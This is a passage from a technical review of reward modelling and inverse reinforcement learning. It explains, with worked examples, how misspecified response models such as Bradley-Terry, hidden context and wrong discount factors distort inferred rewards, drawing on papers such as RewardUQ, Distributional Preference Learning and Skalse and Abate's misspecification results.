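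Steering the model with examples works well. On RM-Bench, a standard test for reward models, its accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, about the same as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model's 70.2%. When the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest answers, it followed that reversed standard with up to 89% accuracy, which the ordinary model cannot do.

To test calibration, Hong and colleagues reversed a share of the examples and checked whether the model reversed the same share of its decisions on new moral dilemmas. With 64 examples, the two shares differed by 7.6 percentage points on average. Whether a model should match the share of reversed examples depends on why the examples conflict. If 30% of the examples are reversed because someone was careless, a good model should ignore those and reverse none of its decisions.

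### RewardUQ: four methods side by side

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty:

- 20 small neural-network heads on one frozen embedding
- 8 adapters
- a Bayesian linear head with a Laplace approximation
- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network 20 times and measures how much the reward changes

The dropout method computes the reward from how much fine-tuning has raised the probability of an answer, without a separate reward head. The experiments used base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, three training sets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, and RewardBench, another standard benchmark, as the test.

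A prediction counts as confident if the intervals around the two rewards don't overlap. The main score rises with the share of predictions that are confident and right, and falls with the share that are confident and wrong. The overlap test ignores correlation between the two rewards. Suppose the rewards for two similar answers each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The standard deviation of the gap between them is then only 0.32, but intervals that extend two standard deviations on each side overlap until the gap reaches 4.

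For calibration, *RewardUQ* groups predictions by their stated probability and compares each group's average with how often the choice went that way. It checks the upper and lower bounds similarly, but penalises a bound only when the observed frequency falls outside it. A model whose bounds were always 0 and 100% would receive no penalty, so the bounds check means little without the confidence score.

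The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but trailed the 20 small heads on one of the training sets. All four methods were similarly calibrated, with average errors typically below 0.1. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Methods with a frozen embedding did much better when the language model had already been trained as a reward model, and they fell behind the adapters and dropout when it had not. The gains from increasing model size diminished, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models' overconfidence.

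This fits the idea that the embedding acts as the hypothesis class, but the better starting models had also learned from about 26 million preference pairs, roughly 100 to 400 times as many as in the new training sets. A head on top of such an embedding treats the embedding as fixed, so its error bars reflect only the new comparisons and leave out any mistakes inherited from the earlier 26 million pairs.

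All four methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. *RewardUQ* says explicitly that the reward is a fixed function and that the logistic link accounts for all the randomness in people's answers. Its uncertainty therefore covers lack of data and nothing else. Suppose one answer leads another by 6, and people pick at random 10% of the time. The better answer then wins 94.8% of comparisons, which Bradley-Terry reads as a lead of 2.9. After 10,000 comparisons of that pair, the error bar would be about 0.05. The calibration test would find no fault, since the predicted 94.8% is correct. (Some reward models also learn a variance for each reward, but that describes noise in the answers and is a different matter.)

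### Classifiers in place of Bradley-Terry

Sun and colleagues question whether a chatbot's reward model needs Bradley-Terry. To pick the best of several answers, a reward only has to rank them correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would suffice. They propose ignoring the pairing. They label each answer "won" or "lost", train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the embedding, and use the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

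More than 12,000 runs compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers, using six language models and two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. Existing reward models stood in for human judges, with error rates from 5% to 38%. Each fitted reward model then picked the best of 500 answers, and the judge's own reward was used to score that answer. The classifiers generally did better, including at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, and were less affected by rising error rates. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the judge's labels were wrong.

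The simulated judges chose according to a logistic function of the difference in reward, so Bradley-Terry was the correct response model in every run. The experiment shows that the correct likelihood isn't always the best training objective for a limited amount of noisy data. It isn't evidence that Bradley-Terry describes people badly, and it doesn't test what happens when judges follow some other rule.

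A classifier's scores also depend on how the modeller pairs the answers, because an answer's chance of winning depends on its opponents. This makes little difference if the opponents are random. But active querying often pairs answers of similar quality, and then good and bad answers each win about half the time, so the classifier would give them the same score.

A reward model that ranks outcomes in the right order can still lead to the wrong choice. An even chance of 0 or 3 has a higher average reward, 1.5, than a guaranteed 1. Taking the square root of each reward preserves the order but lowers the gamble's average to 0.87, so the guaranteed option wins. The sizes of the rewards therefore matter too for a robot that adds up rewards along a path, or a chatbot whose training weighs reward against a penalty for changing too much.

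Sun and colleagues also found that comparing answers to different prompts improved the fitted rewards, especially when the answers to any one prompt were much alike. Answers to different prompts differ more in reward, so the simulated judge makes fewer mistakes. That judge can compare a recipe with a piece of legal advice as easily as two recipes, but people may find such a comparison close to meaningless. The study does not test the assumption that people compare answers to different prompts with the same reward and the same noise as answers to one prompt.

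Bradley-Terry has remained the usual choice since then: *RewardUQ* and Hong and colleagues' model both rely on it.

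## What is learned when the response model is wrong

More data cannot correct a wrong response model. Working out what the fitted reward converges to as the data grow helps identify the errors that remain.

### The best-fitting reward

Suppose that people prefer option a to option b with true probability p(a, b), and that a reward function r, combined with the assumed response model, predicts q(a, b). Maximum likelihood picks the r that makes the recorded answers most probable. As answers accumulate, this becomes the same as minimising

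Σ w(a, b) × KL(p(a, b) ‖ q(a, b))

where w(a, b) is the share of questions about that pair, and

KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the prediction is exactly right and grows as the two probabilities move apart. The reward function that minimises the sum is the best-fitting reward.

A Bayesian model also converges on the best-fitting reward function, so its posterior can become narrow and still be wrong. Each answer multiplies the odds between two candidate reward functions by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that answer. If one candidate has an average divergence of 0.02 and the other 0.03, then 1,000 answers will typically shift the odds towards the first by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The prior contributes one fixed factor, so it soon stops mattering unless it rules out the best-fitting reward.

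When the model is misspecified, the best-fitting reward depends on choices that would otherwise be harmless, including w, the mix of questions, and the measure of fit. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) expects that when the hypothesis class is too narrow, methods with different training objectives will learn different approximations to the truth.

To see what the response model does on its own, give every option its own free number as its reward, so that there is nothing left to gain from a richer reward. A GP with a squared exponential kernel reaches the same fit eventually, because it gives some probability to every way of assigning rewards to a finite list of distinct options. For the Bradley-Terry model, setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives one condition for each option a:

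Σ w(a, b) × logistic(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ w(a, b) × p(a, b)

where both sums run over the other options b. In other words, the model predicts each option's overall share of wins correctly. It may still get the individual pairs wrong.

### The right order with invented gaps

Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, but loses concentration on one question in five and picks at random. They then choose the option they prefer 90% of the time for every pair, including A and C.

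Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 9 to 1 and B beats C at 9 to 1, A must beat C at 81 to 1, or 98.8% of the time. The true odds are 9 to 1, so no set of rewards fits all three pairs. If the modeller asks about each pair equally often, the gap g between neighbouring options is the same on both sides, and the condition for A becomes

logistic(g) + logistic(2g) = 1.8

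The solution is g = 1.63. The model predicts 0.837 for A over B, 0.837 for B over C and 0.963 for A over C, when all three should be 0.900.

Bradley-Terry puts the three options in the right order, which is enough for someone who only wants the best one. But it also makes the gaps between their rewards equal, which has no basis in the data. The respondent might value the options at 10, 9 and 0, or at 10, 1 and 0, and would give the same answers either way. A response model that allowed for lapses at this rate would fit any rewards in the right order equally well, leaving the gaps undetermined.

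Equal gaps imply that B is worth as much as a gamble with an even chance of A or C. Someone who values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0 would much prefer B, while someone who values them at 10, 1 and 0 would much prefer the gamble. After 1,000 answers about each pair, the model's standard deviation for the difference in value between B and the gamble is only 0.06 (using the Laplace approximation), so it assigns a high probability to the two being about equally good.

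The modeller can also change whether the gamble ranks above B by changing the mix of questions. If A against B comes up ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted gaps are 2.12 and 1.55, and the gamble leads B by 0.28. If B against C is the more frequent pair by the same factor, B leads by 0.28.

Even the order of the rewards is sure to be right only when the questions are balanced. Suppose we add a fourth option, D, that the person likes least, and the questions cover only three pairs. A beats D, B beats C, and C beats D, each 90% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model now fits the data perfectly, with rewards of 0 for D, 2.20 for C, 2.20 for A and 4.39 for B. The person's favourite is A, but the model puts B far ahead because B beat C, which beat D. Chatbot data are closer to this case than to the balanced one. Sun and colleagues point out that each answer typically appears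 in a single comparison, and only the embedding links one comparison to the next.

### A perfect fit that favours the worse option

A wrong response model can fit the data perfectly, unlike in the lapse example, where a careful modeller might notice that the predictions are off. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit, 40% prefer B to A by 10 units, and everyone answers according to their own preference. A wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model reproduces this exactly by putting A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. But on average, B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units.

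The same thing can happen with one person, without adding up units across people, which some people object to. Someone might slightly prefer to leave an umbrella at home on dry days and strongly prefer to take it on wet ones. If 60% of days are dry and the data don't record the weather, the fitted reward favours leaving it at home.

The model learns nothing about how strongly people prefer A or B because their answers don't contain that information. A little noise in the answers would help. If each person's answers followed the Bradley-Terry model, people who prefer A by 1 unit would choose it 73% of the time, while people who prefer B by 10 units would almost never choose A. A would then win only 44% of comparisons, and the fitted reward would put B ahead, though by 0.25 rather than the population average of 3.4.

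To apply a random utility model to a crowd, Sun and colleagues assume that each option has one true utility and that differences between annotators are noise, with the same distribution for every pair of options. Under this assumption, which fails here, disagreement can only mean that two options are close in utility. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly note that the model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap in reward. It therefore assigns a gap of zero both to answers that nobody can tell apart and to answers that split people evenly into groups with strong opposing preferences.

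### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of such cases. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward, such as who is answering, the weather, the instructions the raters received or a passing error of judgement. Their hypothetical example is a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly and seriously harms the students who need the money.

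They prove that, when all pairs are equally likely to come up and the reward is unrestricted, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that, in their version, scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. The proof needs only the condition on shares of wins. Suppose the fitted reward of a is higher than that of b. Then a's predicted chance of beating any third option is also higher, and so is its predicted share of wins overall. Predicted and actual shares are equal, so a really does win more often. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, so that a best fit exists even when one option always wins. The argument still works.)

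If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution for every option, the theorem implies that the fitted order matches the order of average utility under mild conditions. Normal noise meets these conditions, so fitting the logistic link to answers that follow a probit model preserves the ranking, provided the questions are balanced.

When the noise differs between options, the ranking can go badly wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Option a was always worth a if a was below 0.8. Otherwise it was worth either 2a or nothing, with equal probability, depending on a variable the model couldn't see. The average worth is a in both ranges, so option 1 is the best on average. But its Borda count is only 0.55, the same as option 0.45, while options just below 0.8 score nearly 0.9. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count.

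Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda count equals its average percentile, which is the share of all options it beats in each hidden context, averaged over contexts. Percentiles flatten extremes, because once an option beats every other, making it ten times better doesn't change its percentile. They point out that this isn't always bad, since giving full weight to extreme preferences could let the small minority who hold them decide.

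Percentiles also depend on which other options are in the dataset. In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer B by 10. If nine more options are added, the 60% might rank A first and B second, while the 40% rank B first, then the nine new options, then A. B now beats 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 more options than A on average, so the fitted reward ranks B first, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The 60% could restore A's lead by pretending to rank B last, which illustrates another of the paper's warnings, that people can gain by misreporting their preferences.

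The fitted reward does not always follow the majority either. Suppose that 51% of people rank A over B over C, 48% rank B over C over A, and 1% rank C over B over A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But if each pair is compared equally often, A wins only 51% of its comparisons, while B wins 74% because it beats C 99% of the time. The best fit therefore puts B ahead of A by 0.69 and predicts that B wins 67% of their direct comparisons, although it actually wins 49%. If the 51% care enough about A, then A also has the highest average utility, and the model contradicts both the majority and the average.

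Changing the algorithm would not be enough to recover average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from comparisons, even an unlimited number of them, ranks average utilities wrongly for some population. The stakes example shows why, because people would give exactly the same answers if they all preferred their chosen option by 1 unit.

They also looked for the effect in real data. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was more harmless. A reward model's input doesn't indicate which standard the rater used. The test measured how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpfulness data, 3.7% after training on the harmlessness data and 25.1%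 after training on both. Mixing the two standards therefore led to more of these errors than training on harmlessness alone, but this doesn't show that the Borda count in particular is the cause, since any single reward would have to compromise between the two.

### Why no reward can absorb a wrong link

Under certain conditions, a short argument shows that no reward function, however flexible, can compensate for a wrong link function.

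Let F be the true link and G the assumed one, and let r be the true reward and r̂ the fitted one. A perfect fit requires

G(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) = F(r(a) − r(b))

for every pair. Undoing G on both sides shows that each fitted gap must be a fixed function m of the true gap, where m(x) = G⁻¹(F(x)). Now take three options. Let the true gap between the first and second be u, and the gap between the second and third be v, so that the gap between the first and third is u + v. The fitted gaps have to add up in the same way, so

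m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

This is Cauchy's functional equation. If the options are varied enough for it to hold for all u and v within some range, then m(2x) = 2m(x), m(x/2) = m(x)/2, and similarly for every other fraction. Because m never decreases, its values at these fractions also determine its values between them, so m is a straight line through zero, m(x) = kx. The true link is then F(x) = G(kx), which can differ from the assumed link only in scale, and that is as harmless as assuming the wrong β.

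Kallus uses the same argument to reach a more optimistic conclusion, that comparisons can determine the reward up to scale when the link is unknown. The proof requires comparisons among at least three answers to the same prompt, and the reward gaps between them must vary enough that small gaps can be added to any larger one.

The argument allows r̂ to have any shape. Taking the square root of the true reward, for example, leaves the gap between 0 and 1 unchanged but shrinks the gap between 100 and 101 to about 0.05. The link depends only on the gap, so r̂ must give both gaps the same size to fit perfectly.

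Fitting a Bradley-Terry model, which uses a logistic link, to choices from a probit model shows how the mismatch appears. Under a probit model with √2σ = 1, a gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.841 and a gap of 2 gives 0.977. Matching these probabilities with a Bradley-Terry model requires gaps of 1.67 and 3.76, but the second gap should be twice the first, which is only 3.34. A Bradley-Terry model that matches the smaller gap therefore predicts 0.966 for the larger one, an error of about 0.01 that few people would worry about.

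Kallus simulated a link that is much further from logistic. Its most extreme version averages two steep logistic curves, one shifted 1.5 units left and the other 1.5 units right. A gap of 1 then gives a probability of 0.56, and a gap of 2 gives 0.94. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these probabilities would require the second gap to be about 11.5 times the first.

In the simulation, a neural network learned from 1,000 comparisons which of ten actions to take, and Kallus repeated this 1,000 times. The network could represent the ideal policy, so a lack of flexibility could not explain poor results. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a policy on comparisons using the logistic link, did well when the true link was logistic and got steadily worse as the true link moved away from logistic. Very flat links also make answers noisier, which hurts every method. But a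 method that estimated the link from the data held up much better, so most of DPO's decline probably came from assuming the wrong link.

The argument works only when the comparisons form a loop. With only two options, or with the three pairs among A, B, C and D above, there are no sums to check, so any link fits perfectly. The link is still wrong in those cases, but the error can't be detected from the data.

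### What a flexible reward does repair

A wrong response model does more damage when the reward is also too simple. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study people who disagree, where each person's own reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that a linear reward fitted to everyone's answers can violate Pareto optimality, the requirement that if every person prefers one option to another, that option gets a higher fitted reward. The violation can occur with Bradley-Terry and with a broad family of other convex losses.

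Their construction uses six options, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) note in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that four are enough. One parameter value in the original proof is wrong, though Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) say in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that it can be corrected. In a numerical version, the reward is the first feature plus twice the second for 90% of people and the negative of the first feature for the other 10%, and every pair comes up equally often.

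| Option | Features | Reward for the 90% | Reward for the 10% | Linear fit | Fit with one free number per option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 3.01 | 4.28 |
| B | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 1.73 | 2.93 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.008 | 1.85 |

Everyone in both groups prefers D to C, but the linear fit, with weights of 1.29 on the first feature and 0.44 on the second, puts C slightly ahead. Any weighted average of the two groups' rewards would put D ahead, so the linear fit is not a compromise between the groups in that sense.

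The two groups disagree about every pair except C and D. The options in those other pairs have very different features, so these comparisons largely determine the two weights. C and D are so similar that no reasonable weights would give them very different rewards, and the unanimous answers about them have little influence. Hollender and Kraiczy describe this as a limited budget, because disagreement keeps the weights from growing. The comparisons that are more common and involve larger feature differences determine how that budget is divided between the weights.

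With one free number per option, the model puts D ahead by 1.85. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) had already studied such unrestricted rewards in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* and, according to Ge and colleagues, showed that the Bradley-Terry model then satisfies Pareto optimality. With balanced questions, the Borda count gives a quick proof. If everyone prefers D to C, then anyone who prefers C to a third option also prefers D to it, so D's share of wins is higher than C's.

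The linear reward could represent every individual in this crowd, and it could have described both groups if the response model had kept them separate. It failed because a single Bradley-Terry reward was used for everyone. A richer reward fixed the symptom but left that assumption in place.

Pareto optimality can still fail with a somewhat richer reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two (with suitable limits on the weights). Their counterexample for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 options, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A model of fixed size can therefore fail in the worst case once there are enough options. A GP can avoid this failure because its slope near C need not match its slope near A and B, so enough unanimous answers about C and D will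 put D ahead.

Better data can also help. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards regain Pareto optimality when the feature differences between compared answers are spread evenly over all directions and have the same length. This setting is idealised, since real chatbot answers don't fill the feature space evenly. But the result suggests that a modeller who must use a simple reward should avoid letting a few kinds of comparison with large feature differences dominate the dataset.

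Neither remedy ensures that the fitted reward follows the majority. Noothigattu and colleagues found that unrestricted rewards sometimes go against it, though Ge and colleagues note that this proof relied on asking about some pairs more often than others. In the 51% example, the fitted reward goes against the majority even when all pairs are asked about equally often and each option's reward can take any value. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a linear reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking even with their evenly spread comparisons.

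Nasipuri and colleagues do satisfy both requirements whenever the majority's preferences contain no cycles. They add a separate adjustment to each option's linear reward and require the total to agree with every unanimous and majority preference by a set margin. The adjustments make such a ranking possible, but the constraints are needed to enforce it, because fitting the adjustments by maximum likelihood would only bring back the Borda count. The adjustments don't carry over to options outside the dataset, so for those the method uses only the linear part, fitted with a penalty for each preference it gets wrong. On a dataset of real annotators' preferences, this produced 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry reward.

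## How large the error in the reward can be

No response model describes a person exactly, so a modeller needs to know whether a nearly correct one leads to a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this question for demonstrations and finds one alarming answer and one reassuring one. The paper describes the reward by parameters θ, fits θ by maximum likelihood, and measures the response model's error by the KL divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

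### A person built around the data

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a small error in the assumed response model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove that for any assumed model, dataset and tolerance ε, some hypothetical person differs from the model by a divergence of less than ε in every state and for every reward, yet the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible.

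The proof constructs this person from the dataset. The person follows the assumed model almost everywhere, but if their reward is one particular θ*, far from the fitted value, they are also strongly attracted to a tiny interval around each action in the dataset. The intervals are so narrow that this attraction barely changes the person's overall behaviour.

In a version of their example, someone sets a dial between 0 and 1, and the reward for setting a is a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), so a θ near 1 favours high settings and a θ near 0 favours low ones. The learner assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, sees the single choice 0.99, and infers that θ is near 1. If people with θ near 0 are in fact 1,000 times as likely as the model predicts to pick a setting within a window one millionth wide around 0.99, the divergence changes by only about 0.003, but a θ near 0 becomes by far the best explanation of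 the choice.

Only about one in 1,700 of such a person's choices would fall in that window. With many choices, the learner would detect the general tilt towards low settings and correct itself. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to occur in practice.

### A bound that depends on curvature

The reassuring result is that, under a condition called strong log-concavity,

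expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the divergence between true and assumed behaviour at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. The condition is that the log-probability of every action, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least c. With a single parameter, this means that its second derivative never rises above −c.

The printed proof takes one average over the wrong distribution, but a shorter argument gives the same bound when data are unlimited. Because of the curvature, moving from the best-fitting θ̂ to the true θ* must lower the average log-likelihood by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖². The same drop also equals D minus the divergence that remains at the best fit, D_fit. Therefore

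‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (D − D_fit)

This version needs the curvature condition only for the assumed model, where the modeller can check it, but checking D would require knowing the true reward. The formula also shows that the estimated reward is wrong only to the extent that changes in the reward can compensate for the mismatch. The rest of the mismatch shows up as poor fit.

The factor 2/c can be large. In an earlier example, one answer led another by 6, people picked at random 10% of the time, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model gave a lead of 2.9. The divergence in that example is only 0.11, but the logistic curve is almost flat at a lead of 6, so c is about 0.0025 and 2/c is about 811. The bound allows an error of up to 9.5, and the actual error is 3.1. If leads never exceeded 1, 2/c would be about 10.

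Log-concavity can fail when people plan ahead. It requires that once an action becomes less likely to be chosen as θ rises, it never becomes more likely again at higher values of θ. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a 3 × 3 grid, where θ ranges from 0 to 10. Moving up is the best first step when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also bound D for two specific biases, a wrong belief about the dynamics and a wrong discount factor. Both bounds are linear in the size of the bias, but the constants are large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound on D is 500, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

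The paper's experiments are more encouraging, because the error in the reward rose steadily with the divergence in each case, without sudden jumps. In three gridworlds, a simulated person chose between a distant goal with an unknown reward and a nearer waypoint worth 1, with lava around and a 30% chance of slipping. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In the game Lunar Lander, the unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad, and the simulated pilots either misjudged the engine's power or were still learning.

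Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people, who tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these people, then tested response models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play in varying proportions. The error in the inferred position shrank as the mixture came closer to the imitated policy.

All of these experiments had a single unknown number with a limited range, so they provide little evidence about a flexible reward. Mixing in the right answer is also an easier way to make a model more accurate than a researcher has in practice, because a researcher improving a model of people doesn't know which changes would bring it closer to the truth.

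### What happens to the bound when the reward is flexible

Hong and colleagues don't discuss nonparametric rewards, so what follows is an inference from the argument above. If each of n options has its own free reward, a single comparison carries no information about the other options, so its log-probability is flat in most directions and c is zero. The argument still works if c is instead the curvature averaged over all questions. When every pair comes up equally often and the options are closely matched, that average is about 1/(2n), so 2/c is about 4n and grows without limit as n increases.

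The bound is on the total squared error over all n options, so the average per option is at most about 4D, however large n is. A flexible reward should therefore be about right on average if the comparisons are balanced, the response model is nearly right, and no preference is very lopsided.

The error can still be large for a particular option. Suppose people consistently overrate one of 1,000 options by the equivalent of one unit of reward. Only 0.2% of the questions involve that option, so D is about 0.0002, yet the fitted reward for that option is wrong by a full unit. A weighted sum of two features couldn't raise the reward of that option alone, and much of the mismatch would remain as a poor fit.

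Unbalanced comparisons allow larger errors. If 100 options in a row are each compared only with their neighbours, and a bias adds 0.1 to every gap in the same direction, D is about 0.001. The two ends are then 9.9 units too far apart, even though the model fits the data perfectly.

Demonstrations also cannot determine the reward in some directions, however much data there is. The best-known example is potential shaping, which gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path the additions cancel, apart from an amount fixed by the starting point, so the person behaves exactly as before. A reward model that can assign any value to each transition always has such directions, and the curvature along them is zero. Hong and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a single θ fits best.

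### Mistakes that leave the best policy unchanged

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) treats two rewards as equivalent if they agree either on which policies (rules for acting in every state) are optimal or on how all policies rank. A response model tolerates a given mismatch if every reward that reproduces the person's behaviour under the model is equivalent to the person's true reward. The model must also be able to produce the observed behaviour, and when the model is correct, any reward inferred with it must be equivalent to the true one.

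They applied this criterion to three standard response models, including maximum causal entropy, the version of the maximum-entropy model that handles random outcomes.

| Assumed model | Finds the right optimal policies if the person | Ranks all policies correctly if the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always optimal | fits the model exactly | no guarantee |
| Boltzmann-rational | takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
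| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description | fits the model, with any amount of noise |

The Boltzmann-rational model performs best. Choi and Kim's simulated demonstrator, who acted at random 20% of the time, satisfies the condition in the middle column, so a learner would still identify the best action. This guarantee requires a reward flexible enough to reproduce every choice probability exactly, which a weighted sum of a few features often can't do.

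The walker at the fork, who had one path home on the left and three through the park on the right, does not meet the condition. Suppose the left path is better by 0.5 and the walker follows the maximum-entropy model. The walker turns right 65% of the time because there are more routes that way, and a Boltzmann-rational learner concludes that the park is better.

Even the positive results hold only in the environment where the person acted. If the dynamics or the discount factor change, none of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies, even when the model is correctly specified.

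### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics either. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error in either would still give a similar ranking of policies. Their 2024 follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proves that this is not guaranteed.

The proof uses a distance between rewards that ignores scale and shaping. It is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. This holds for every response model that shaping can't affect, in any environment where actions matter.

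Their explanation uses a traveller who can go directly to a destination, say home, or stop on the way, say at a café. Suppose the reward for going to the café rises by 0.99x and the reward for going home from there falls by x. These changes cancel under a discount factor of 0.99, so a learner that assumes that factor can't determine x. If the true factor is 0.98, the changes make the detour better by 0.01x. With x = 1,000, that is 10 units, enough to reverse most preferences.

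A similar argument applies to the dynamics. On a slippery floor, someone who steps right might move straight right or along either diagonal, with equal probability. One reward function could assign 1 to each of the three outcomes. Another could assign −1 to going straight and 2 to each diagonal. Both average 1, so people with these rewards would behave identically. If the floor dries and every step goes straight, stepping right has a reward of 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

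Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking, for any response model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward. Someone whose rewards are all nearly equal behaves almost at random, and so does someone with exactly the opposite preferences. Acting on the wrong ranking does little harm to a person who is nearly indifferent. But a careless person with strong preferences can also behave almost at random, and acting on the wrong ranking then does them a lot of harm.

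The 2024 paper criticises Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between reward parameters. Doubling a reward changes its parameters a lot without changing its ranking. A tiny reward and its negative have almost the same parameters but opposite rankings. The paper also objects that the assumption of a single best-fitting reward fails in most real cases. Both criticisms are fair, and the second matters more for a flexible reward.

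### Simulated people with known biases

Worst-case proofs don't show how often large errors happen. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with a range of biases, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and an illusion of control. It mainly used 20 small random environments, each with 64 candidate rewards. The true reward was always among the candidates, so the hypothesis class did not cause any of the errors.

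When the learner assumed that these people were Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were sometimes worse than having no data. The measure was log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the true reward. If all 64 candidate rewards are equally likely at first, a learner that ignores the data has a loss of 4.2. A learner that becomes confident in a wrong candidate and gives the true one a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9.

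In one example on a 5 × 5 grid, a person who plans no more than four steps ahead heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond their horizon. A learner that models the person as Boltzmann-rational assumes that they considered both rewards, and concludes that the nearby one can't be much smaller than the distant one.

Chan and colleagues also found that a learner that assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength usually did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a low discount factor, did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

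A bias can even help a learner that models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their reward, so their driving carried almost no information about it. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, which gave the learner about half the information it needed. How people acquire biases and whether a learner can discover them from data are separate questions.

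Some of the harm in these simulations may have come from setting β too high. The Boltzmann-rational learner used a fixed β of 10, which treats people as fairly reliable. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it.

Suppose a person prefers A to B by 1 unit, and the learner considers only this reward and its opposite. If the true β is 0.5, the person picks B 38% of the time. After seeing the person pick B once, a learner that assumes β = 0.2 puts the odds in favour of the wrong reward at 1.2 to 1, while a learner that assumes β = 5 puts them at 148 to 1.

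This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β is harmless, because their result applies to unlimited data and a reward whose size can change to compensate. Ghosal and colleagues gave the learner five responses and a fixed set of 1,000 candidate rewards.

They recommend measuring β first, by asking people to act on rewards that the experimenter already knows. In their simulations, estimating β from four known rewards with five responses each worked almost as well as knowing the true β. They report that a fitted β also improved inference when people had systematic biases. A lower β probably helps by keeping the learner from becoming certain too soon, but it can't make the best-fitting reward correct, so with enough data a short-sighted person would still mislead the learner.

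Which feedback to collect also depends on β. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most useful early on and comparisons were most useful later, for fine-tuning. But Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are very unreliable, so starting with demonstrations isn't always best.

### Options the person never had

The largest reversals in these experiments came from a mistake about which options people had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, without noticing a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

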